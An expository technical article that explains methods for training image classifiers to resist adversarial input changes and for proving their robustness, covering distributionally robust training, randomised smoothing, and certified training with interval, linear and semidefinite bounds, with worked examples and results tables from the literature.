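worst average loss within ρ = the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + the average of φ(z₀) ]

The guarantee relies only on the upper limit in this theorem, which has a short proof. The surrogate is defined so that moving z₀ to z produces a loss of at most φ(z₀) + γ × c(z, z₀). The average loss under attack is therefore at most the average surrogate plus γ times the average cost. Since the average cost is at most ρ, any γ gives a valid upper limit. Proving that the best γ gives the exact answer is harder and requires the loss and the cost to be continuous.

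### Why the search can succeed

The method depends on finding the maximum in the surrogate. This is easy if the function being maximised is concave, meaning that it is shaped like a single hill, so walking uphill from anywhere leads to the top. A network's loss is generally not concave in its input, but subtracting γ times the squared distance bends the function downwards in every direction, and a large enough γ makes it concave.

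The more sharply the loss can bend upwards, the larger γ must be. A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and Sinha and colleagues require γ to exceed L. A network of ReLUs generally has no finite L, because a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Sinha and colleagues adapt an argument by Katz and colleagues to show that finding the worst change is NP-hard for such networks. They recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number x into eˣ − 1, so its slope has no jump.

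Training repeats two steps:

1. Take a training image and climb from it by gradient steps (15 in most of the experiments) on the loss minus γ times the cost.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the image that the climb reached.

This is nearly the same as training with PGD, except that the penalty pulls the image back towards the original, whereas PGD cuts off any change that leaves the norm ball. With a smooth loss and a large γ, each gradient ascent step closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to the maximum. Sinha and colleagues also proved that the weights approach a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, at the same rate as in ordinary training. Their method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

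The proof of fast convergence covers the squared Euclidean cost but not the square of the largest change to any pixel. Under the latter cost, an attacker who has changed one pixel a lot can change the others by smaller amounts without increasing the penalty, so the penalty doesn't make the function curve downwards in every direction. But most benchmarks for image classifiers measure distance by the largest change.

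### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the input is a single number z, the loss is z²/2 and the cost is (z − z₀)². The original input is z₀ = 1 and γ = 2. The surrogate is then the maximum of

z²/2 − 2(z − 1)²

The loss contributes 1 to the second derivative and the penalty contributes −4, for a total of −3, so the function has a single maximum. Its slope is 4 − 3z, which is zero at z = 4/3. A search that starts at 1 and moves by 0.2 times the slope goes to 1.2, then 1.28, then 1.312, covering 60% of the remaining distance with each step. With γ at 1/2 or lower, the penalty would be too weak to stop the search, and z would increase without limit.

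At the worst point, 4/3, the loss is 8/9. The input has moved by 1/3, a squared distance of 1/9, so the surrogate is 8/9 − 2/9 = 2/3. For a budget of ρ = 1/9, the upper limit is γρ + φ = 2/9 + 2/3 = 8/9, which equals the loss at the worst point.

The same γ also gives an upper limit for other budgets, but a looser one:

| Budget ρ | Distance moved | Upper limit with γ = 2 | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
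| 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.167 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.667 | 2.000 |

To get an exact answer for a budget of 1, we would have to lower γ to 1. The worst point is then 2, the surrogate is 1, and the limit is 1 + 1 = 2.

### The certificate

Developers have only a sample of n training examples, so the certificate needs an allowance for the difference between the sample and the true distribution. With high probability:

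worst average loss within ρ of the true distribution ≤ γρ + the average surrogate on the sample + a sampling error

The certificate is tightest when ρ equals the average cost of the changes that the search made, which is 1/9 in the example. A developer therefore chooses γ first and finds out afterwards which budget it suits. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed γ may be the best choice for some budget, but isn't guaranteed to be close to the best for the budget the developer wanted.

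The sampling error is a more serious difficulty. It grows with the number of weights d and shrinks with the number of examples n, roughly as √(d/n). For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4.5, and other factors in the formula usually make the error larger. A network that guessed evenly among ten classes would have a loss of only 2.3, so the full certificate is probably worthless for most modern networks. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out when they plot their certificates. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026, title shortened) studies such terms for optimal-transport distances like this one and for a related family.

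A developer can avoid the sampling error by averaging the surrogate over a test set. This gives an upper bound on the worst average loss for those test inputs, but not for the population they came from.

### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues first tried the method on points in a plane, where they could see a network's boundary. The points nearer the origin formed one class and the points further out the other, with an empty ring between them. The correct boundary is therefore a circle. About 70% of the points were in the inner class, so a robust network's boundary should lie further out in the gap to protect the larger class.

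They trained small networks with ReLUs and with ELUs, using γ = 2. Ordinary training and single-step adversarial training produced lopsided boundaries with both. The new method pushed the boundary further out in both cases, but it stayed lopsided with ReLUs, for which the proof does not hold. With ELUs the boundary was symmetrical, and near the budget that training had achieved, the certificate without its sampling error was almost equal to the worst loss on test data.

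The MNIST experiment used a small ELU network and a γ of about 0.37. All the training methods compared, including ordinary training, reached at least 99% clean accuracy, so robustness at this level sacrificed almost no accuracy on normal digits. Under PGD attacks with either a Euclidean or a maximum-change limit, the new method made fewer errors than single-step, iterated or PGD training, all of which used a matching Euclidean radius. Its errors also looked more reasonable. When an attack altered an 8 just enough to make each network misclassify it, the network trained with the new method classified its altered digit as a 3, and the digit did look like a 3 to a person.

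The advantage disappeared when Sinha and colleagues halved γ to allow the attacker larger changes, and the methods performed much more alike. They also compared their method with networks trained specifically against maximum-change attacks. After training with a large budget, their method did better on unaltered digits and on attacks too small to notice, but worse on large attacks, particularly maximum-change ones. They describe their method as just another heuristic when the attacker's budget is large.

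Their last test had no images. In the cart-pole task, a program must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, for up to 400 time steps. The program learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring in each situation. For the robust version, Sinha and colleagues replaced each new situation during training with a nearby one that was worse for the program, and charged for the size of the change as before. They then altered the physics:

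| Test conditions | Ordinary training, mean steps | Robust training, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains under conditions that neither program was trained on. They fit the distributional view well, since stronger gravity shifts every situation a little. Sinha and colleagues compared the method only with ordinary training here, because they had no equivalent radius for the other adversarial methods.

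### Does the proof apply to the networks that did well?

On MNIST, the function being maximized was concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the search may have stopped at a local maximum below the global one. The surrogate would then be too low, and the calculated limit could fall below the true worst loss. With the smaller γ, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. The MNIST certificate is therefore a well-founded estimate but not a proof. In the 2020 version of the paper, Sinha and colleagues call this experiment "unprincipled" because they had not chosen γ to satisfy the theory.

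That version also shows what happens when γ does satisfy it. Sinha and colleagues derived an upper bound on L from the size of the weights in each layer. For their MNIST networks, the bound was between one and two million. They then attacked networks trained with different values of γ, allowing a maximum change of 0.05 or 0.10 per pixel:

| Training | Error on clean digits | Error at 0.05 | Error at 0.10 |
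|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| γ = 1, too small for the proof | 1.5% | 11.2% | 48.4% |
| γ = 10 million, large enough for the proof | 1.5% | 96.6% | 100% |

When γ is 10 million, the penalty for changing an image is so large that the search barely alters it, and the method becomes ordinary training. The network that resisted attack was trained with a γ about a million times too small for the proof to apply.

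Much of this gap may come from looseness in the bound, which multiplies worst cases across the layers, so the true L could be far lower. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried to lower the bound by penalising large weights during training. The heaviest penalty brought it down to about 800, but error on clean digits rose to about 12%. With γ = 1,000, the network's error at a change of 0.05 was 43.6%, compared with 43.3% for ordinary training with the same weight penalty. They could not easily find a setting that satisfied the proof, kept clean error below 10% and was noticeably more robust than ordinary training.

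They had the same problem with photographs of 120 breeds of dog. For ResNet-50, a standard deep network, the bound was too large to be useful. They kept most of the network fixed, fed the features it extracted into a small smooth classifier, and applied the method to those features. The bound for that classifier was 822.5, and they could choose a γ well above it. But the guarantee then covers changes to the features, and a small change to the pixels can change the features a lot. When they trained the whole network against changes to pixels, the method was competitive with other methods but had no proven guarantee.

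This explains why others have classified the method differently from its authors. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) lists it with the heuristic defences, as one of several with substantial theoretical support but no formal verification during training. That description seems right for the networks that performed well.

### Using noise to make a network smooth

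Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, found another way to obtain a smooth loss. They add random noise to the input and average the results, a technique called randomised smoothing. Averaging rounds off the corners of a ReLU network, so developers don't have to replace its units. If the loss never exceeds M and the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, they prove that the averaged loss is L-smooth with

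L = 2M / σ²

For a loss capped at 5 and a σ of 0.25, L is 160 whatever the size of the network, far below a bound of a million or more. During training, the search maximises the average loss over several random draws of noise, minus the usual penalty for distance. Yang and colleagues report better resistance to attacks than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Those results come from attacks, so they don't show how strong the certificates are.

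The certificate from Yang and colleagues also covers a weaker attacker than it may seem to. They prove that the worst loss of a smoothed classifier is never higher than that of the original classifier at the same budget. But they measure the budget as the distance from the clean data to the altered data with the noise already added, so the noise uses up some of it. In an image with many pixels, the noise can account for most of that distance. The proof works because the noisy distributions are a subset of those the original attacker could choose, and the maximum over a subset can't be higher. The theorem does not cover an attacker who uses the full budget before the defender adds noise.

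### From average loss to individual answers

If the proof does apply to a network, the certificate limits the network's average loss under attack. This limit also gives a minimum robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that stay correct under attack. A network can misclassify an input only if it gives the correct class a probability of 50% or less, which means a loss of at least 0.69. If the certified average loss on a test set is 0.07, at most about 10% of the inputs can be wrong under attack. The certificate covers ordinary norm-ball attacks with a Euclidean radius of √ρ, because moving every input by at most √ρ keeps the average squared distance at or below ρ. Robust accuracy at that radius must therefore be at least about 90%.

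However, this calculation doesn't identify which inputs are safe. A per-input certificate does, and someone relying on the classification of a particular scan or road sign needs that information. Yang and colleagues prefer the average because a per-input certificate can guarantee a wrong answer, but this is a weak objection to certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers.

The duality theorem can also provide a certificate for a single input, and Sinha and colleagues suggest using it to examine particular test inputs. For an image z₀, no change of length √ρ or less can raise the loss above γρ + φ(z₀). If that total is below 0.69, the answer cannot change from right to wrong. But when γ is large, the certified radius is tiny even if the surrogate φ(z₀) is zero, because the γρ term alone reaches 0.69 after a small change. With γ at two million, it does so at a length of 0.0006, less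 than a sixth of one grey level in a single pixel. With γ at 1,000, the length is 0.026, or about seven grey levels in one pixel.

### An attacker who shares the budget among inputs

Because ρ limits only the average size of the changes, an attacker may leave most inputs unchanged and change a few a great deal. If the average squared distance can be at most 0.01, the attacker can move every input by 0.1, or move one input in a hundred by 1 and leave the rest alone. This attacker is stronger than one who must stay within 0.1 of each input, so a guarantee under the average limit covers more attacks but is harder to obtain.

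Bai and colleagues measured the difference on five defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Under the usual rule, each colour value could move by up to 8/255. Under a shared budget, the maximum change could differ from image to image, provided that its root mean square over the test set was at most 8/255. Their attack spent nothing on images that the network already misclassified, and made larger changes to images whose loss rose more steeply. They then trained each network for up to 20 more passes through the original training images, using a version of TRADES with a shared-budget attack. The table gives attack accuracies before and after this extra training:

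| Extra data in the original training | Per-image limit, before | Shared budget, before | Per-image limit, after | Shared budget, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES, 2019) | 57.05% | 42.99% | 59.99% | 50.53% |
| None (2024 network) | 60.14% | 43.76% | 62.12% | 53.42% |
| Additional photographs | 66.44% | 50.99% | 63.39% | 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 70.92% | 53.16% | 68.71% | 58.02% |
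| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 70.62% | 52.14% | 69.19% | 55.93% |

Sharing the budget lowered accuracy by 14 to 19 points, so accuracy under a per-image limit is a poor guide to accuracy against this attacker. The extra training recovered some of the loss in every network, but it lowered clean accuracy by about 1 to 3.5 points. It also made the three networks that had used extra data less accurate under the per-image limit. Bai and colleagues think this happened because the extra training used only the original images. They suggest training from scratch against both attackers at once, which would take much more computation.

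Bai and colleagues avoid choosing γ by working with the budget directly. For a small budget δ, they estimate the worst loss as the ordinary loss plus δ times a measure of how steeply the loss rises across the dataset. The estimate requires a limit on the slope of the loss but not on how sharply it bends, so it suits a wider range of networks. But because it leaves out the bending, it can fall below the true worst loss. Bai and colleagues therefore keep the shared-budget attacker of Sinha and colleagues but give up the certificate.

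## How can a network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

Sinha and colleagues' proof did not apply to their most attack-resistant networks. Around the same time, several groups took a more direct approach, calculating for each image an upper limit on how far any change in the norm ball could mislead the network, and training the network to keep that limit low. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calculated the limit for networks that were already trained in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). They then made the calculation part of training in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018).

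### Verification as a maximisation

Suppose the correct class of an image x is y. For any wrong class i, the violation is the score of class i minus the score of class y. It is negative when the network prefers the correct class. Verification asks how large the violation can get in the perturbation set:

maximise over x′ in B(x): score of i at x′ − score of y at x′

If this maximum is negative for every wrong class, the network classifies every allowed version of the image correctly. An attack gives only a lower limit on this maximum, but a proof needs an upper limit. Both papers therefore use a relaxation, an easier problem whose maximum is always at least as high. If the relaxed maximum is negative, the true one is too.

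Other requirements can take the same form. In one test, Dvijotham and colleagues used a network that forecasts, day by day, whether a software project will pass 40 updates. They calculated how many times an attacker could flip the forecast by changing the network's inputs by up to 3%. In another test, they limited how far an attacker could shift the predicted sum of two handwritten digits.

### Interval bounds

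The simplest relaxation computes a range of possible values for every unit in the network, one layer at a time. It starts from the lowest and highest values that the norm ball allows for each pixel.

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant. To get the lowest output, we take the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For the highest output we do the reverse. If two inputs both lie between 0 and 1, the output 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 and 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. In symbols, with W⁺ for the positive weights, W⁻ for the negative ones, and l and u for the lower and upper limits:

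new l = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new u = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so we can apply it to both ends of the range, and −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

These ranges are always valid, but they are often much too wide because each unit's range is computed for its own worst case, even when no single image could produce all of them together. The excess width grows from layer to layer.

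### Linking the units

A tiny network shows the problem. Its input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. It has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and both equal ReLU(x). The margin by which the correct class beats the wrong one is

margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

The two units are always equal, so the margin is always 0.1 and the network is robust. Interval bounds show only that each unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which allows h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 1.1. The margin would then be −0.1, so the proof fails.

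The dual approach uses a Lagrangian relaxation to recover the lost connection. We first give every stage of the network its own variable: z₁ and z₂ for the inputs to the two ReLUs, and h₁ and h₂ for their outputs. In the real network, four equations tie these together: z₁ = x, z₂ = x, h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂). The relaxation lets each variable take any value in its interval, whether or not the equations hold. In exchange, it adds a term for each equation to the violation, which here is minus the margin:

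(h₂ − h₁ − 0.1) + μ₁(z₁ − x) + μ₂(z₂ − x) + λ₁(h₁ − ReLU(z₁)) + λ₂(h₂ − ReLU(z₂))

The numbers μ and λ are called multipliers. We choose them first and then maximise the expression over all the variables.

Any choice of multipliers gives a valid upper limit. When a real image passes through the network, all four equations hold, so every added term is zero and the expression equals the true violation. The relaxed problem includes all these real cases along with many impossible ones, so its maximum cannot be lower than the maximum over the real cases.

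A good choice makes the impossible cases harmless. With multipliers of 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second, at both stages, h₁, h₂ and x all cancel, leaving

−0.1 + (z₁ − ReLU(z₁)) − (z₂ − ReLU(z₂))

Both z₁ and z₂ are positive throughout their intervals, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the brackets are zero. The violation is at most −0.1, which proves the true margin of 0.1. Other choices are valid but less useful:

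| Multipliers for units 1 and 2, at both stages | Upper limit on the violation | Proved margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| ½ and −½ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

If the multipliers are all zero, the added terms disappear and the results are the interval bounds. The last row shows that badly chosen multipliers can give a looser bound than that, but the bound still holds.

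For a full network, the multipliers make the maximisation easy because they let the program handle each variable separately. Where a variable appears only in a linear term, the program picks the top or bottom of its interval, depending on the sign of the coefficient. For the input z to a ReLU, the expression is μz − λReLU(z), which has two straight pieces. Its maximum is at one end of the interval or at zero, so the program checks those three points. Similar formulas cover smooth units such as the sigmoid.

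Dvijotham and colleagues also proved that the upper limit is a convex function of the multipliers, so a simple downhill search approaches the best multipliers. They can stop the search at any time and still have a valid limit. On networks with smooth units, they allowed the search five minutes for each image and wrong class. The proved error rates nearly matched those from the best attack for changes of up to 2 of the 255 steps in a pixel's value.

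Even the best multipliers may leave a gap. The gap comes from unstable units, whose input can be negative for some images in the norm ball and positive for others. Suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1. The true output at an input of 0 is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.5, because it replaces the bent line of the ReLU with the triangle between the bend and the straight line joining its ends. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give the same limit as a linear program (an optimisation problem in which every formula is linear) built from these triangles. If a unit is always on or always off, the triangle shrinks to a line and there is no gap.

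### Training a predictor and a verifier together

Searching for good multipliers takes many steps per image, which would be too slow during training. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the verifier, to estimate them from the correct label and the internal values of the predictor, the network that classifies the image. This works only because every set of multipliers is valid. If a proof required multipliers that were exactly optimal or met strict conditions, a network's approximate output would be useless.

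The two networks share one loss:

loss = (1 − κ) × L(P(x), y) + κ × log(1 + ζ)

L is the ordinary loss of the predictor P on the unaltered image, and ζ (zeta) is the upper bound on the violation, calculated using the verifier's multipliers. The weight κ (kappa) sets the importance of the proof relative to ordinary accuracy. The formula as printed is undefined when ζ is −1 or lower, as it should be for a safely classified image, so the program presumably used a variant such as log(1 + e^ζ).

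Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the predictor on a batch of images and compute interval bounds for every layer.
2. Run the verifier to get multipliers for each image.
3. Use the multipliers to calculate ζ, and then the loss.
4. Adjust the verifier's weights to lower the loss, which tightens the limit.
5. Adjust the predictor's weights to lower the same loss, which makes it more accurate and easier to verify.

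Both networks are trained to lower the loss, whereas the attacker in adversarial training tries to raise it. Poor multipliers make the predictor look less safe than it is, while a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, argue that this difference matters for training as well as for testing. Because training lowers the loss, it can drift towards weights for which the attack happens to be weak. Training on an upper limit on the loss instead tends to avoid weights for which the limit is loose.

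Dvijotham and colleagues found that they had to start with a radius of zero and increase it steadily over the first half of training. For handwritten digits they set κ to 1, which removes the ordinary loss. The network still learns to classify, because a proof for the whole norm ball also covers the unaltered image. For CIFAR-10 they set κ to 0.5.

### Two other relaxations from the same period

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) had already trained networks using the triangle relaxation. They showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a valid limit, so they didn't have to solve a linear program for each image.

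Ordinary training uses a backward pass to find how sensitive the loss is to each earlier value. At every ReLU, the pass multiplies the sensitivity by 1 if the unit is on and by 0 if it is off. Wong and Kolter do the same for units that are always on or always off throughout the norm ball. For an unstable unit with limits l and u, they multiply by u / (u − l), so a unit whose input lies between −1 and 3 gets a factor of 3/4. Starting from the margin and working back to the pixels gives a lower limit of the form

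margin of the simplified network at x − ε × (sum of the absolute sensitivities to the pixels) − a correction for unstable units

Without the correction, this is the formula for a linear classifier under attack. In the tiny network above, both units are always on and their contributions cancel, so the sensitivity to x is zero and the method proves the full margin of 0.1.

The method also needs limits l and u for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter find these one layer at a time by applying the same procedure to each hidden unit as if it were an output. This gives tighter ranges than interval arithmetic but takes much longer, because the program must pass a separate vector through the network for every pixel and every unstable unit. Training on MNIST took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

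They also proposed a use for the certificate when the correct label is unknown. A system can check whether the network gives the same answer throughout the norm ball around a new input, and raise an alarm if it can't prove this. If an attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and changes it within the radius to cause an error, the alarm will always go off. The original image lies in the norm ball around the altered one and gets a different answer, so no proof can exist. The system will also flag some harmless images.

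Raghunathan and colleagues worked on networks with a single hidden layer. They calculated a limit on how steeply the violation can rise anywhere, not just at the original image. Finding the steepest possible slope means choosing which units are on, which resembles a famous hard problem about dividing a graph in two. They used the best-known approximation to that problem, a semidefinite program. It treats products of pairs of variables as new variables, and so accounts for how the units move together. The result depends only on the weights, so they needed just one limit for each pair of classes. They trained the multipliers alongside the weights, whereas Dvijotham and colleagues used a network to predict them for each image. Their MNIST network had a clean error of 4.2%, and they proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could raise the error above 35%.

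Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) extended the semidefinite approach to deeper networks. One of its examples compares the relaxations on the problem of finding the largest possible sum of two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), when each input lies between −ε and ε.

| Method | Upper limit on the sum |
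|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4ε |
| Triangles (linear program) | 3ε |
| Semidefinite program | about 2.41ε |
| True maximum | 2ε |

Interval bounds allow both units to reach 2ε at the same time, although x₂ pushes them in opposite directions. The triangles partly account for this, and the semidefinite program accounts for more of it.

### Results on one network design

Dvijotham and colleagues compared four kinds of training on similar small networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They reported error rates, so the proved limit in the table below is 100% minus certified accuracy. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

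| Data and maximum change | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Ordinary | 6.57% | 87.45% | 100% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
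| SVHN, 0.01 | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

On MNIST, the network from predictor-verifier training misclassified at most 4.44% of digits under any allowed change, fewer than the adversarially trained network misclassified under PGD alone. Training took 6 minutes to match Wong and Kolter's results and 20 minutes to reach its best, though on a slightly faster processor.

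The predictor-verifier network may not be more robust than Wong and Kolter's, even though its proved limit is lower. Its true error lies between 2.87% and 4.44%, and that of Wong and Kolter's network lies between 4.11% and 5.82%, so the ranges overlap. The designs also differed slightly, since only Wong and Kolter's first layer halved the image resolution. In their follow-up paper, Wong and colleagues retrained Wong and Kolter's original design with the same kind of limit and got a proved limit of 4.48%, with a clean error of 1.26%. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from the training settings. A larger network lowered the limit to 3.67%.

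Training for provable robustness reduced accuracy far more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the predictor-verifier network misclassified more than half of the unaltered images and was provably robust on only 26.67% of the test set. An adversarially trained network of the same design had a clean error 12 percentage points lower and almost the same error under attack. On SVHN, adversarial training gave clean and attacked errors that were each about 10 points lower. A much larger adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which Dvijotham and colleagues list for comparison, had a clean error of 12.7% and an error under PGD of 54.2%, again with no useful proof.

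A bigger network did not help certified training in the same way. Wong and colleagues trained a residual network, in which shortcuts carry values past some layers, with 4.2 million weights. At the slightly larger radius of 8/255, its proved limit was 78.22% and its clean error was 71.33%, both worse than the small predictor-verifier network's. They explain that keeping the limit low penalised large weights so strongly that many weights shrank to zero and much of the network went unused.

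To get around this, they trained a series of networks, each on the images that the earlier ones could not certify. This cascade lowered the proved limit to 70.95%, but its clean error was 70.77%. They also greatly reduced the computation needed during training. They passed a few dozen random vectors through the network and used the median result to estimate the sum of the sensitivities' absolute values, rather than computing every sensitivity. They could still compute the exact limit on the finished network, so the estimates did not weaken the proof.

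### How much did the learned multipliers help?

Dvijotham and colleagues also trained networks with a verifier that always outputs zero, which amounts to training on interval bounds alone. They compared it with two kinds of learned verifier. The direct kind computes each layer's multipliers from that layer's inputs and the label. The backward-forward kind passes information back from the output and then forward, so the multipliers for one layer can depend on the others. All the comparisons used κ = 1, and the proved limits were computed from the verifier's output without searching for better multipliers.

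| Verifier | MNIST: clean error / proved limit | SVHN: clean error / proved limit | CIFAR-10: clean error / proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.29% / 5.00% | 24.80% / 45.92% | 60.12% / 72.21% |
| Direct | 1.20% / 4.44% | 22.50% / 42.93% | 59.38% / 70.79% |
| Backward-forward | 1.28% / 4.72% | 16.59% / 41.52% | 58.89% / 71.36% |

The zero verifier always did worst, but the gap was large only on SVHN, where learned multipliers lowered the proved limit by 4.4 points and the clean error by 8 points. They lowered the proved limit by about half a point on MNIST and 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. Even the zero verifier's proved limit of 5.00% on MNIST was better than the 5.82% of Wong and Kolter, whose relaxation is tighter.

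Interval bounds are usually far too loose to check a network that already exists, but during training the network can change to suit them. In the tiny example, training could set the weights so that the margin no longer depends on a cancellation between h₁ and h₂, and interval bounds would then be enough. A tighter relaxation restricts the network less, but training with a loose one can still produce a network that the same relaxation can verify. Training on interval bounds alone later became one of the most successful methods.

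The table also shows that a lower proved limit came with a higher clean error on CIFAR-10. With κ at 1, the direct verifier gave a proved limit of 70.79% and a clean error of 59.38%. The network in the main results, with κ at 0.5, had a proved limit 2.5 percentage points higher but a clean error 8 points lower.

The learned multipliers could also be improved. For the SVHN network with the backward-forward verifier, the verifier's own output gave a limit of 41.52%. A full search for multipliers lowered this to 37.56% on what appears to be the same network, since the clean and attack errors are identical.

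### What a limit of 100% means

All the adversarially trained networks in the comparison had a proved limit of 100%, meaning that the method could not prove a single test image robust. The PGD results suggest that an attack could not change every answer, since PGD caused errors on only 4.66% of MNIST images. A limit of 100% is true of every network, even a perfectly robust one, so by itself it does not show how robust a network is.

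Raghunathan and colleagues tested how much of the failure was due to the relaxation. They took three MNIST networks, each trained in a different way, and applied three kinds of proof to the same 1,000 digits with a maximum change of 0.1. The entries are the shares of digits without a proof, except in the first row, which gives the error under attack:

| | Trained on their 2018 slope limit | Trained with Wong and Kolter's method | Adversarially trained |
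|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| New semidefinite proof | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear-program proof | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Slope-limit proof | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The adversarially trained network ranked worst of the three under the linear program but best under the semidefinite program, which proved robustness for at least 82% of the digits. The two older methods were useful only on networks trained with them. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute part of this to unstable units. On a typical digit, about 20% of the hidden units were unstable in the network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, compared with 75% in the network trained on the slope limit. The triangles leave a gap only at unstable units, so Wong and Kolter's training had produced a network that suited their method of proof.

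An exact check can determine whether a small network is robust on a given input. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) first proved that most ReLUs were always on or always off. That made it practical to give each remaining ReLU a variable of 0 (off) or 1 (on) and search the combinations. For a small convolutional MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method, they found a successful attack on 4.38% of the digits and a proof of robustness for all the rest. The 4.38% is much closer to the 4.11% that PGD found on Wong and Kolter's network than to the proved limit of 5.82%. Raghunathan and colleagues report that the same exact method gave a certified error of 7.2% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. Adversarial training can therefore produce a network that is provably robust on most digits, even if a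 linear program can't prove it.

These stronger proofs need a lot of time and memory. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per digit on an ordinary processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. Dvijotham and colleagues came close to the best proved limit on their MNIST network with 15 milliseconds per image. They could get useful limits for adversarially trained networks only by using smaller, fully connected ones and penalising large weights. Even then, the limits were weaker than those from predictor-verifier training at every time budget.

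Dvijotham later helped make the semidefinite approach practical for larger networks. Standard solvers need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of units. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues rewrote the problem so that almost any non-negative multipliers give a valid limit, as in the dual approach. Each step of the search then needs only a few passes through the network, and memory grows in proportion to the number of units. On an adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST, with a maximum change of 0.1, certified accuracy was 88%, compared with 1% using linear programming. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum change of 2/255, it was 40%, compared with 6%. Neither network had been trained to be easier to verify.

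## What can be proved today, and what does the proof leave out?

The semidefinite proofs of 2020 could certify networks not trained for easy verification, but they were slow and worked only on small networks. Most later work changes the network to make the proof easier. Some developers train on interval bounds and then check the finished network with a stronger program. Others build networks whose scores cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes. Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, but it must run the network on thousands of noisy copies of each input.

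### Training on interval bounds

In 2018 Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained networks on interval bounds alone, as the predictor-verifier method does when its verifier always outputs zero. For each image, they use the bounds to work out the smallest lead that the correct class could have over each other class. They then calculate the loss as if all those smallest leads occurred together:

loss = w × (loss on the original image) + (1 − w) × (loss at the smallest leads)

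The weight w starts at 1 and falls to 0 during training. The radius grows from zero, as in predictor-verifier training, because an untrained network's intervals are too wide for stable training at the full radius.

Interval bounds are the loosest of the common relaxations, yet methods built on them now give the best results in certified training against input changes limited by the maximum norm. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call this perhaps surprising. A network can adapt to whichever bound its developer uses, but that alone doesn't explain why a looser bound does better than a tighter one.

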